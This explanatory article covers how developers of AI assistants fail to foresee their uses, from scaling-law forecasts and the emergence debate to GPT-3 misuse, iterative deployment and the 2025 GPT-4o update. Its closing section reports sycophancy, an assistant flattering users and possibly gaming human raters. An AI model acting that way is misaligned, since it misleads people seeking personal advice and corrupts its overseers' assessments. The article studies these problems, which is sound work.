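# Unanticipated uses of general-purpose AI assistants

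## Why developers cannot list an assistant's uses in advance

A general-purpose AI assistant takes requests in ordinary language on almost any subject. Well-known examples are OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and Anthropic's Claude. People ask these assistants to draft letters, correct computer programs, explain homework and help them decide whether to leave a job. The companies that build them planned for some of these uses and learned of others only by watching how people used the assistants.

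Most makers know what their product is for. A firm that sells a spam filter, for example, can write a specification (a statement of what the product must do) and test the filter against it. The maker of a general-purpose assistant cannot do the same. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a paper by researchers in Valencia, Cambridge and elsewhere, traces the difficulty to the missing specification, since there is no single task or range of inputs on which a developer could try to maximise performance. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that learns from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. Its abilities in arithmetic or translation come from that training, not from engineers writing them in one by one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that "we grow them more than we build them."

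### Three ways a forecast fails

An intended use is one the developer had in mind when designing, testing or describing the product. An unanticipated use is one the developer did not list before release, or listed but wrongly judged rare or unimportant. The term is neutral, since an unexpected use may do a great deal of good. Before a release, developers rely heavily on evaluations, which are prepared tests of a model's ability or behaviour. No evaluation exists for an unknown unknown, which is a use or risk that nobody has thought of.

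Sometimes nobody anticipates a use. In July 2020, OpenAI unveiled GPT-3, then the largest known language model, which was essentially trained to guess the next word. Lynch (2021), in *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, reported that developers and early users soon showed it could produce charts and websites from plain-language descriptions. According to Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, the company learned from a user's Twitter post that GPT-3 could produce websites.

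A developer can also list a use but think it marginal. This probably happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023 as a search engine that could hold a conversation. Some early testers talked with it at length, and in one case it declared its love to a newspaper columnist. Microsoft seems to have expected long conversations to be rare, though this is inferred from what its staff said afterwards. A spokesman said in a Washington Post report, which The Day reprinted as *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*, that most sessions were short and 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft executive, said in a radio report carried by WFAE (2023) that the company had expected "a handful of scenarios where things didn't work properly". Microsoft still capped the number of consecutive questions on one topic. Mehdi put the number of testers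 at a million, so there would have been many long conversations even if they made up only a few per cent of the total. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* describes complaints made before the launch.

A developer can also anticipate a use but misjudge its effects. Meta trained a model called Galactica to write scientific-sounding papers, and people used it for that. According to The Day, some of these papers explained the benefits of eating glass, in academic language and with citations, and Meta took the tool offline. A longer list of uses would not have helped, because Meta had advertised this use and misjudged only its effects.

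### Predictable averages, unpredictable particulars

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) gave an influential account, before ChatGPT's release, of why so much about large models is hard to predict. It argues that a model's general performance is highly predictable before training, but its specific abilities, the inputs it will receive and the outputs it will produce are not.

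Developers can predict a model's loss, the quantity that training reduces. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the word that actually came next. Averaged over a large and varied body of text, loss falls very regularly as developers increase the model's size (counted in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it), the amount of training data and the computing power in proportion. This relation, called a scaling law, is a power law, which forms a straight line on a graph with two logarithmic axes. It held over several orders of magnitude with tiny deviations. A company can use it to estimate the loss it can reach with a given budget. Lower loss also tends to go with better overall results across many tasks, so the law makes a very expensive training run look like a reasonable investment.

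A model's overall performance does not determine how well it will do at any one task. On three-digit addition, every version of GPT-3 below 6 billion parameters answered correctly less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter version reached 8% and the 175-billion-parameter version reached 80%. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, since a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Any one task is a very small part of what a model can do, and performance on it can change quickly even when overall performance changes slowly.

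The same paper includes a forecast that worked. The researchers gave models of increasing size a person's age, gender, occupation and past film ratings, and had them predict that person's rating of another film on a scale from 1 to 5. The typical error fell smoothly, from 1.06 for the smallest model to 0.94 for the largest. Predicting each film's average rating gives an error of 0.98, and the best specialised system had an error of 0.82. By extending the curve, the researchers estimated that a language model would need 800 trillion parameters to match the specialised system. A developer could use that estimate, mostly as a reason to drop the idea. But before anyone could make the forecast, someone had to think of film recommendation and find a set of ratings to test it on.

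With open-ended inputs, the problem starts before developers have a task to plot. A language model accepts whatever a person types, so an ability can stay unknown until somebody types something that brings it out. The paper's example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, meaning they trained it further on material of that kind. With the right inputs, players could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities. The game's maker, Nick Walton, had noticed in 2020 that people were using it to test GPT-3. He warned that it made a poor test because the first response to any custom prompt came from the older GPT-2. Players therefore had less direct access to GPT-3 than the paper suggests, though people plainly wanted it.

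An assistant's outputs are hard to predict even when the input is fixed. When researchers asked an assistant to say something offensive, it replied with a list of offences by other AI systems and got details wrong.

### A use that the researchers opposed

To show how a model can have an ability that goes unnoticed, Ganguli and colleagues ran an experiment on predicting recidivism, or whether a person will reoffend. They used records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which the news organisation ProPublica had analysed. The records include whether the defendant committed another crime within two years and a risk score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates whether this will happen using 137 features, excluding race.

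An earlier team had turned such records into short written descriptions and shown them to people with little or no experience of criminal justice. Ganguli and colleagues gave the same descriptions to language models. Each description stated the defendant's sex, age, charge, prior convictions and juvenile record, and ended by asking whether this person would commit another crime within two years. Before each case, the model received 50 solved examples, less than 1% of the data. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to "Yes" and "No" as the next word, then checked the answer against what had happened. They ran everything twice, with and without the defendant's race in the description.

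Accuracy rose with model size. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS. Mentioning race in the description did not significantly change the model's accuracy, but it increased the racial disparity in false positives, meaning people who were predicted to reoffend but did not. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.92 times the rate for white defendants under COMPAS, 1.5 times under the language model without race in the description, and 2.21 times with it.

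The ratios do not tell the whole story. With race included, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 12.6% of the white ones; for COMPAS the rates were 45% and 24%. The language model was therefore more lopsided and at the same time made fewer false accusations against either group. (Dividing 30 by 12.6 gives about 2.4 rather than 2.21, so the exact ratio deserves some caution.)

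The researchers did not want anyone to use a language model to predict recidivism, and they agreed with critics who say machine learning should not be used for that task at all. They chose it because people did not typically use language models for it and because any reader would see the harm, whereas most hidden abilities would pose subtler problems. The racial bias was only part of their point. Nobody had built these models to judge defendants, yet after 50 examples one of them came within three percentage points of a specialised tool. The researchers thought large models probably had many similar undiscovered skills.

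The paper notes several limits to the experiment: data of this kind contain measurement errors, and no algorithm can satisfy all of the many definitions of fairness at once. The experiment also arguably demonstrates an ability rather than a use, since no court was involved. Accuracy rose gradually with model size, but the ability stayed hidden because nobody had tested for it, and a smoother curve would not have revealed it sooner.

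### The dispute over abrupt abilities

The sudden jumps in ability attracted more attention than the questions nobody had asked. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gave these abilities their usual name, "emergent", and defined them as absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, so that nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) raised a serious objection in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, where they argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the models.

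Their reasoning starts from the scaling law. Suppose a model with N parameters has an average loss per token of (N/c)^α, where a token is a small unit of text, c is a positive constant and α is negative, so that loss falls as N grows. The probability of getting a single token right is then

p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly towards 1. A test of addition, however, usually gives credit only when the entire answer is right. If the answer has L tokens, and if one treats errors on them as independent (the authors admit that they are not), the probability of a correct answer is about p^L.

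Steady progress on individual digits can look like a leap in correct sums. If an answer has four digits and each digit is one token, a model that gets each digit right 30% of the time gets the whole answer right 0.8% of the time. At 53% per digit, it gets the whole answer right 8% of the time, and at 95%, 81% of the time. These whole-answer rates are close to GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, but the per-digit rates are chosen for illustration.

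Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the GPT-3 family with two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a count of wrong tokens, the same outputs showed smooth improvement. When they kept accuracy but used many more test questions, they found that the small models scored above chance, which earlier tests had been too short to detect. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, over 92% of the abilities that others had labelled emergent appeared under two measures, both of the all-or-nothing type. They also produced a jump in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported one, by choosing a harsh enough measure. They concluded that some of the published cases of emergence look like products of the analysis, but not that emergence is impossible.

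Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* collected replies to the paper by Schaeffer's team. Tianshi Li of Northeastern University observed that the paper does not explain how to predict which measures will show a jump, or when, so the abilities remain unpredictable in that sense. Alex Tamkin of Anthropic said that some jumps persist under continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) gives evidence for this. It rescored two multiple-choice examinations using the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and again using the Brier score, a measure of squared error that Schaeffer's team had recommended. Performance still rose sharply only after training loss had dropped below a certain point.

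The reply most relevant to use came from Jason Wei, who had compiled a list of emergent abilities. He argued that in arithmetic, only the right answer matters. A bookkeeper has no use for a total with three correct digits out of four. If people take up an assistant for a job only when it is reliable enough, use can begin abruptly even though the underlying ability grew gradually. Schaeffer and colleagues come close to this point when they say they know of no study on whether human judgement has such thresholds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the question of suddenness as contested, but which side is right may not matter much to a developer trying to guess what people will do with a product.

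### How well researchers can forecast abilities now

Researchers have tested how often a larger model's score on a particular task can be predicted. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see whether performance followed a simple function of loss, one that becomes linear after a standard transformation. It did on 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, scattered widely, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

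The forecasts were also sensitive to small changes in experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, gave an erratic curve in one research group's set-up and a clean one in another's, although the two differed only in details such as model architecture, formatting and the number of answer choices. Changing the text on which researchers measured loss could reverse which training data appeared to work better. The 39% figure comes from one study's models and tasks and might not hold for others, and Lourie and colleagues think better technique may overcome some of the difficulty. Still, the figure gives some support to the impression Ganguli's team reported in 2022 that abrupt jumps affect a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

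Work from 2026 has produced new methods for predicting what models can do, but no general solution. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), accuracy often follows a simple law under controlled conditions but frequently departs from it under realistic ones. One reason is post-training, the additional training after a model has learned to predict text. It can bring out latent abilities, so two models trained with similar amounts of computing power may differ greatly. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to predict performance without a fixed formula for the curve, but it too describes reliable prediction on particular tasks as an unsolved problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) has a more modest and perhaps more useful aim. It ranks models against one another by measuring how each one processes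 an expert's worked solution, and does not try to predict absolute scores.

This is progress for a company deciding which model to train, but it covers only tasks that somebody has already written down. If a method needs an expert's worked solution, developers cannot apply it to a job that no one has thought of giving the model.

### Why knowing every ability would not be enough

Even a complete and accurate list of what a model can do would not be enough to predict what people will do with it, because the list would describe only the model. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats outcomes such as performance and safety as the joint result of a task, a system and a user. It holds that where a user's interests or values are at stake, a prediction has to account for the user and the circumstances of use.

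Most obviously, developers cannot tell from a model's abilities what people will need it for. A model that can write a persuasive letter can help job applicants, tenants in dispute with a landlord, and scammers, but nothing inside the model determines how many of each will use it.

How people use an assistant also depends on its price. The film experiment found that language models could recommend films, but the researchers expected no commercial use of the ability in that form for several years, because a model large enough to compete might never repay its cost. When prices fall, a job that was not worth giving to an assistant can become worth it, even if the assistant's abilities have not changed. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a data team that looks for the cheapest model able to handle each piece of work. Such a team will change its habits whenever a supplier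 changes its prices.

Whether people use an assistant for a task also depends on their alternatives. A court that already has COMPAS gains little from a language model that is slightly less accurate, but a person who has a legal question and can't afford a lawyer may well accept an answer that a lawyer would find thin. People used AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, to try out GPT-3, most likely because the game was open to them when more direct routes were not.

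Uses are even harder to predict because users form habits only after release. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* notes, in discussing dependence on such systems, that someone who works with an assistant for months adjusts their requests based on what succeeded and failed before. A student who starts by checking one equation may end up bringing every assignment. A survey before launch could not capture these later requests because they depend on how the earlier ones went.

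Connecting an assistant to new tools can also add uses, even if the model's abilities stay the same. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it composed every answer from what its network had learned in training. Developers have since linked models to other tools, which the models call on at their own discretion, according to an article from the Max Planck Society. An assistant in a chat window can write a short program, but the user has to copy the text and run it. The same ability has more possible uses once the assistant can open the user's files and run the program there. The list may grow again whenever another company offers a new connection.

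Developers can make money without predicting specific uses. Ganguli and colleagues observed that it may be impossible to say in advance which applications will succeed, but that a company can still rely on broad averages, because a better model will be worth more across the whole range of applications. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Amodei similarly called the societal side particularly hard to predict, including when people will use AI in a given application.

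### Amodei's "million people"

Amodei had also described the problem from the developer's side. On 14 February 2023, on stage at a conference on generative AI, he recalled working on GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research and said "You have to deploy it to a million people" before discovering some of what it can do. The original report of the remark is *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023), a Washington Post article of 17 February that The Day reprinted under another headline.

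Amodei said that while training GPT-3, OpenAI found abilities it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and writing Python code. He said the company learned only after the release, from the tweet mentioned earlier, that the model could also build websites in JavaScript. He worried that a company could make a model that is very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

Amodei's remark is about abilities. It extends to uses only by the reasoning of the previous pages, which makes the developer's position worse. His figure of a million looks rhetorical, since he offered no measurement to support it. In his own story, staff also found some surprises before any outsider used the model. The discovery of the websites depended on a user who chose to post about it. The developer learns nothing from people who find a use and keep it to themselves, which is one reason Anthropic later began to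 search conversation data for unreported uses.

The journalists read the remark less charitably, as a sign that companies have a financial reason to release first and deal with harms later, since releasing a product shows them what they can sell. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, complained in the same article that the companies were "using the public as subjects in an experiment". Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, called Microsoft's quick release of Bing irresponsible. But he also said in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) that a firm that tries to foresee every type of interaction may take so long that "you're going to be undercut by the competition", and that where to draw the line is "very unclear".

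Amodei's remark and Marcus's complaint are compatible, since some discoveries may require large numbers of users, and those users may never have agreed to make them. Ganguli's team had recommended more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm before others do, and evaluations that look for new abilities instead of measuring familiar ones. Both would leave fewer surprises for the public. A developer can also begin with far fewer than a million people and widen access as it learns, a practice called staged release, which OpenAI had already tried with GPT-3's first customers.

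## GPT-3, 2020 to 2022: the misuse OpenAI expected and the misuse it found

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to its first outside customers on 11 June 2020 but kept the model on its own computers. A customer's program sent text to OpenAI through an API (application programming interface, a connection between one company's software and another's) and received GPT-3's continuation. Customers could try the model on almost any task in English, often by showing it a few examples of what they wanted.

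When OpenAI (2020) announced the API, it gave three reasons for not publishing the model itself. Selling access would pay for research, and few organisations could afford to run so large a model. OpenAI also found it "hard to predict the downstream use cases of our models", so it thought it safer to widen access gradually than to publish a model it could not take back.

Customers therefore had to apply, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended the product was, who would use it and what the developer would do about misuse. They worried most about products that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, as AI Dungeon's players more or less could. From the beginning, OpenAI also said it would cut off anyone who used the API for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking popular support).

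### Why OpenAI concentrated on disinformation

OpenAI's main fear, that its model could make disinformation campaigns cheaper, dated from GPT-2, the model before GPT-3. It was part of the reason the company held back the full version of GPT-2 when it announced the model in February 2019. OpenAI released larger versions over the following months and watched online forums for signs of abuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its researchers reported that they had seen people with little technical understanding discuss misuse, but had found no direct misuse in public forums. They added that state-backed groups are harder to watch.

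*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced GPT-3, lists spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes alongside misinformation. It warns that malicious uses are hard to anticipate because people repurpose a model for things its makers never intended. The researchers judged that the threat from people with low or moderate skills was "not immediate", since discussion of misuse on forums had died down after GPT-2's release and they knew of no successful attempt.

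Part of their reasoning was that unreliable output limits the size of a disinformation operation. If a bot writes nonsense even 1% of the time, someone still has to read every post before it goes out, so the operation cannot grow very large. This argument fits propaganda better than spam. A fake citizen who posts gibberish may expose a whole campaign, but a spammer who sends thousands of advertisements loses very little if one in a hundred makes no sense.

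Disinformation was also a major topic at a workshop on GPT-3 described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). One participant doubted that the danger was large and thought human writers might still be cheaper. Others expected automation to cost much less than training and paying people. They agreed that somebody should measure the difference in cost.

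### What the March 2022 review reported

*Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), by Miles Brundage and seven colleagues at OpenAI, describes what the company had learned from almost two years of running its API. OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its examples were spam promoting dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

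OpenAI had built its rules and detection systems around the risks its research stressed, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malicious software from Codex, its code-writing model. It changed them as it found real cases of misuse through post-deployment monitoring, the study of how people use a released system and with what effects. This monitoring included reviewing customers' products, limiting how much text each customer could request, and reviewing past incidents.

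OpenAI distinguished misuse that it "didn't anticipate" from misuse that it had anticipated but had not expected "to be so prevalent", but did not say which examples belonged to which category. Medical spam seems to belong to the second, since both the GPT-3 paper and the launch rules had mentioned spam. It also looks like the work of moderately skilled people, a group the paper had described as no immediate threat, although OpenAI did not describe those responsible.

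Racist role-play is more likely to have surprised OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper did examine race, by having the model complete phrases such as "The Black man was very" and measuring how positive or negative the resulting words were. That test was designed to detect prejudice as a flaw that might slip into the model's answers, and it did not cover users who ask for racist material and enjoy it.

The two mistakes call for different remedies. If nobody thought of a use, the developer has to search more widely. If the use was already on the list, the developer has a rule against it and needs more staff and better detection to enforce it.

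OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics, but it published no breakdown of the hundreds of actors, so outsiders cannot tell how common medical spam was compared with political disinformation. The cases it caught do not show that disinformation was rare, because a competent state-backed group would try not to be caught. The application process may also have deterred some of these groups.

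OpenAI also admitted that it had filtered toxic material from GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had at first treated the model as an internal research project rather than a product. It admitted, too, that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy.

### The limit on output length

One of OpenAI's early safeguards did little because it was based on a wrong picture of the threat. In earlier influence operations (covert campaigns to sway public opinion), people had written long misleading articles by hand, and GPT-3 could take over that work. In the paper introducing GPT-3, OpenAI had already described the model's ability to write several paragraphs that readers could hardly tell from human writing as a "concerning milestone". OpenAI therefore capped the length of the text GPT-3 would generate.

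OpenAI set the cap on the assumption that dangerous text would be long and that limiting length would reduce abuse. It then ran a pilot that let a few customers generate long texts, to find out when it could safely allow this. It concluded that restricting output had little effect on policy violations.

OpenAI also came to believe that short texts that spread misleading content, or increase engagement with it, could be a greater risk than long ones. A cap on output length cannot do much about these. If a false article already exists, a propagandist may need several hundred brief comments that make it look popular more than a second article, and each comment would fit within the limit.

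The pilot is fairly weak evidence, though. OpenAI gave no figures for the cap, the customers or the violations. Customers selected for a pilot are probably better behaved than the people the cap was meant to stop, and the result concerned policy violations in general, not influence operations. The pilot still gives good reason to doubt that length was a useful warning sign, but less reason to think that long-form propaganda was harmless. OpenAI said only that short content "could be" worse.

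### Why existing tests missed the misuse

OpenAI found that the academic benchmarks it had used, which are standard sets of test questions, often did not reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Researchers rarely write these tests with a commercial product in mind, and they had no experience of running these models for large numbers of customers.

Some tests were too narrow. The GPT-3 paper includes a typical one, in which researchers gave the model openings such as "The detective was a" and compared how likely male and female words were to come next. Male words were more likely for 83% of the 388 occupations tested. OpenAI later cited measuring only occupational gender bias as an example of too narrow a focus.

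Other tests were too broad because they grouped every kind of bad output under "toxicity". An advertisement for a worthless pill can be polite, so a test that looks for abusive language may well pass it. The advertisement is harmful because it makes a false claim and reaches thousands of people, and OpenAI complained that existing tests tended to leave out such details of use and context.

The form of the tests was also a problem. Many used multiple-choice questions, although people mostly misuse a language model by having it write text. The prompts often differed in style from those of real users. Some tests did not check whether a model obeyed a safety instruction in the prompt, and some left out kinds of output, such as erotic content, that OpenAI had found to accompany misuse.

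OpenAI responded by creating new measures of toxicity and building its own classifiers, programs that detect hate speech, harassment, violence, self-harm and erotic content. It also used the classifiers to remove such material from the training data for later models. The company acknowledged that filtering can introduce its own biases and that individual outputs are hard to judge reliably.

In June 2022 OpenAI and two other developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, published *Best practices for deploying language models*, a set of joint recommendations based on their experience with APIs. It names spam, fraud and astroturfing as examples of uses that providers should forbid. It also recommends that providers enforce their rules with measures such as rate limits and monitoring for unusual activity, and that they publish what they learn about misuse.

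### Surprises that helped people

Some unexpected uses of the API were also beneficial. OpenAI cited the large-scale synthesis of qualitative feedback as an application that had previously been infeasible. Reading 20,000 customer comments and working out what people are complaining about would take weeks, so in many companies nobody does it. A language model can go through the comments and summarise the main themes. The GPT-3 paper had listed beneficial uses such as grammar help, code completion and storytelling in games, but not this one.

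OpenAI also heard of very large productivity gains in copywriting and summarising, which sometimes created jobs and sometimes displaced them. It said it did not understand the net effect. It also did not consider every popular use good for everyone, since fully automated copywriting may benefit its publishers but make public information worse.

Some safety work helped customers in ways OpenAI had not expected. OpenAI had developed InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow users' intentions, as research on keeping AI systems under human direction. Developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original because it stayed on task. OpenAI had also limited the rate of requests to curb spam, and these limits helped customers control their spending.

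OpenAI knew much less about the good uses of GPT-3 than about the bad ones. A company that monitors only for harm tends to learn about benefits through anecdotes. OpenAI had systems for catching misuse and said it had stopped hundreds of actors, but it gave no similar count of people GPT-3 had helped in unexpected ways.

### The argument for staged release

OpenAI drew a general lesson from this history and made it a policy called iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, learning from how people use it, and improving the safeguards before the next release. Staged release applies the same idea to a single model. The argument for releasing early holds only if use reveals things that testing cannot, the early harms are small enough to be worth the lessons, and the developer can act on what it learns by withdrawing access.

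GPT-3 supports the premise about testing, but more strongly for some discoveries than for others. Imaginative testers might have thought of racist role-play before the launch, but they could not have found out how many people would send medical spam, because that depended on the behaviour of people who did not yet have access.

In *LLMs beyond the lab*, Mollen (2025), a philosopher of technology at Delft, adds that benchmark results may not carry over to the places where people use a model. Mollen connects the limits of testing and forecasting with the Collingridge dilemma: society can shape a technology most easily when it knows least about the effects, and has lost much of that control by the time it knows more.

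*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which limited use by OpenAI's staff exposed failures in a new model that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and restored access under closer monitoring.

However, lessons from one model may not apply to the next. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said in Nolan (2025), *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time. OpenAI's new systems might differ a great deal from its old ones. OpenAI partly concedes this in its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

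A developer can also rely too heavily on this premise and test less. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped assessing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It would instead rely on its terms of service and on monitoring after release. OpenAI had built its first defences around the threat of persuasion and manipulation. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights manipulated media, called the change a mistake because models were growing more persuasive. An AI safety researcher outside the company thought it reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

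### Users as test subjects

Gary Marcus had complained about Bing that companies were experimenting on the public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, made the same complaint about iterative deployment, telling Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

Mollen accepts that research in real conditions is necessary, but argues that real-world research on AI has trouble meeting the principles that govern research on human subjects, and that weak oversight makes this harder. Those principles are to avoid harm, do some good, respect people's autonomy and share the risks and benefits fairly. *Shaping the Emerging Norms of Using Large Language Models* (2023) describes an early dispute of this kind. After the co-founder of a mental health service announced on Twitter that it had tried a language model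 on its users, people asked whether those users had given informed consent and whether anyone should test an unproven technology on them.

OpenAI can reply that the developers who were its first customers knew what they were joining, because they had applied for access and the launch announcement invited them to help "explore the strengths and limits" of the technology. But the developers' own customers may not have known that GPT-3 was involved, and the people who received spam about dubious medical products had not agreed to any of it. Starting with a company's own employees, as OpenAI did in 2026, answers the objection better, although it will not show what spammers do.

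### Whether early harms are small

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published in 2023, argued that a gradual transition would let people work out what they want from AI "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI hoped to avoid giving society only one chance to get things right. The misuse found in GPT-3 seems to have been low-stakes in this sense, since spam and racist role-play caused harm but did not threaten a catastrophe.

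In September 2025, Matthew Raine challenged the premise that the stakes were low before a US Senate subcommittee. His 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. In his *Written Testimony* (Raine, 2025), he recalled that on the day Adam died, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken publicly about getting "feedback while the stakes are relatively low". Raine asked, "low stakes for who?"

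OpenAI's premise is about society, which can recover from a great many mistakes, but Raine's question is about a person. A mistake that does little harm to society can destroy a person's life, and improving the next model won't undo that. Raine also cited reports that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week. If those reports are right, some of the risk to users came from haste, which the need to learn from real use can't excuse.

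The size of early harms also depends on how many people have access. A problem that affects one user in 100,000 might not appear in a private beta of a few thousand people, but it would affect a thousand people in a product with 100 million users. A small first stage therefore limits harm, but it also hides the rarest problems until many more people are exposed to them.

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it would significantly change its plans if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted. In its 2025 statement, it accepted that some risks may become unacceptable even given the benefits. It might then test a model only in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

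### Whether a developer can withdraw access

OpenAI cut off API access for users it caught misusing GPT-3. Cutting off access prevents further misuse but can't undo the consequences of earlier misuse, such as spam already sent.

A company that publishes a model's weights, or parameters, cannot reverse the decision, because anyone with a copy can run the model without the company. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first model with open weights since GPT-2 (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). OpenAI said that determined attackers could retrain such a model to get round its refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access.

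OpenAI's answer is to test for the worst case before publishing. It trained gpt-oss for harmful purposes to see how dangerous the model could become. It also asked outsiders to examine its methods, including METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, and adopted 9 of their 17 recommendations. This is a sensible precaution, but it fits awkwardly with OpenAI's preference for learning from use, which it favours because it thinks testing cannot reveal everything. OpenAI cannot take back open weights once it has published them, so it has to rely on testing when deciding whether to release them.

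Releasing a model in stages can still help a little. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in increasing sizes, starting with a 124-million-parameter version. When it released the 774-million-parameter version in August 2019, OpenAI said that malicious use of that model could change its plan to publish the largest, with 1.5 billion. OpenAI could then have withheld the largest version, though it could not have recalled the smaller ones.

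### Who has to prove what

By 2025 the dispute had become partly about the burden of proof. OpenAI wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AI able to do nearly any mental task as well as a person) to arrive in a sudden leap, and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution". It now expected steady progress, in which developers learn from each system how to make the next one safe.

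Brundage, the first-listed author of the 2022 review, had left the company by then and objected to this history. According to Nolan, he said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 step by step and shared lessons at each stage, which was entirely consistent with iterative deployment. He also said that none of its caution had depended on expecting a leap. He feared that, under the new account, people would need "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before they could slow a release, and he considered that a very dangerous attitude towards advanced systems.

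Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he called "one of the most important things we've figured out". He also wrote that the company should err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its restrictions as evidence comes in. Brundage describes OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in similar terms. Even if the worry proved mistaken, the caution may still have been reasonable, because OpenAI learned that the model was fairly harmless partly by releasing it slowly.

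In 2026 OpenAI released its models widely but set stricter conditions for the most capable ones. In September it was preparing to release Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for its abilities in cyberattack and defence. That rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and Astra also went through a voluntary government review, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). However, OpenAI's safety framework, adopted in April 2025, allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

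On 30 November 2026, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman went further, arguing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their proposal would require developers to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. That would put the burden of proof on developers, which is much closer to what Brundage had wanted.

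## ChatGPT as a personal adviser: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made the assistant far too ready to agree with ordinary users, who were asking it about their plans, health and relationships. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later wrote that one of its biggest lessons was how people had come to use ChatGPT for personal guidance, meaning advice on what to do in their own lives.

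The fault is called sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user when it should not. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident adds that a sycophantic model may exploit quirks in the people who rate its answers, making the answers look better without improving them.

### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the April update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. It expected a fairly subtle change and published little about it, though Sam Altman wrote on X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

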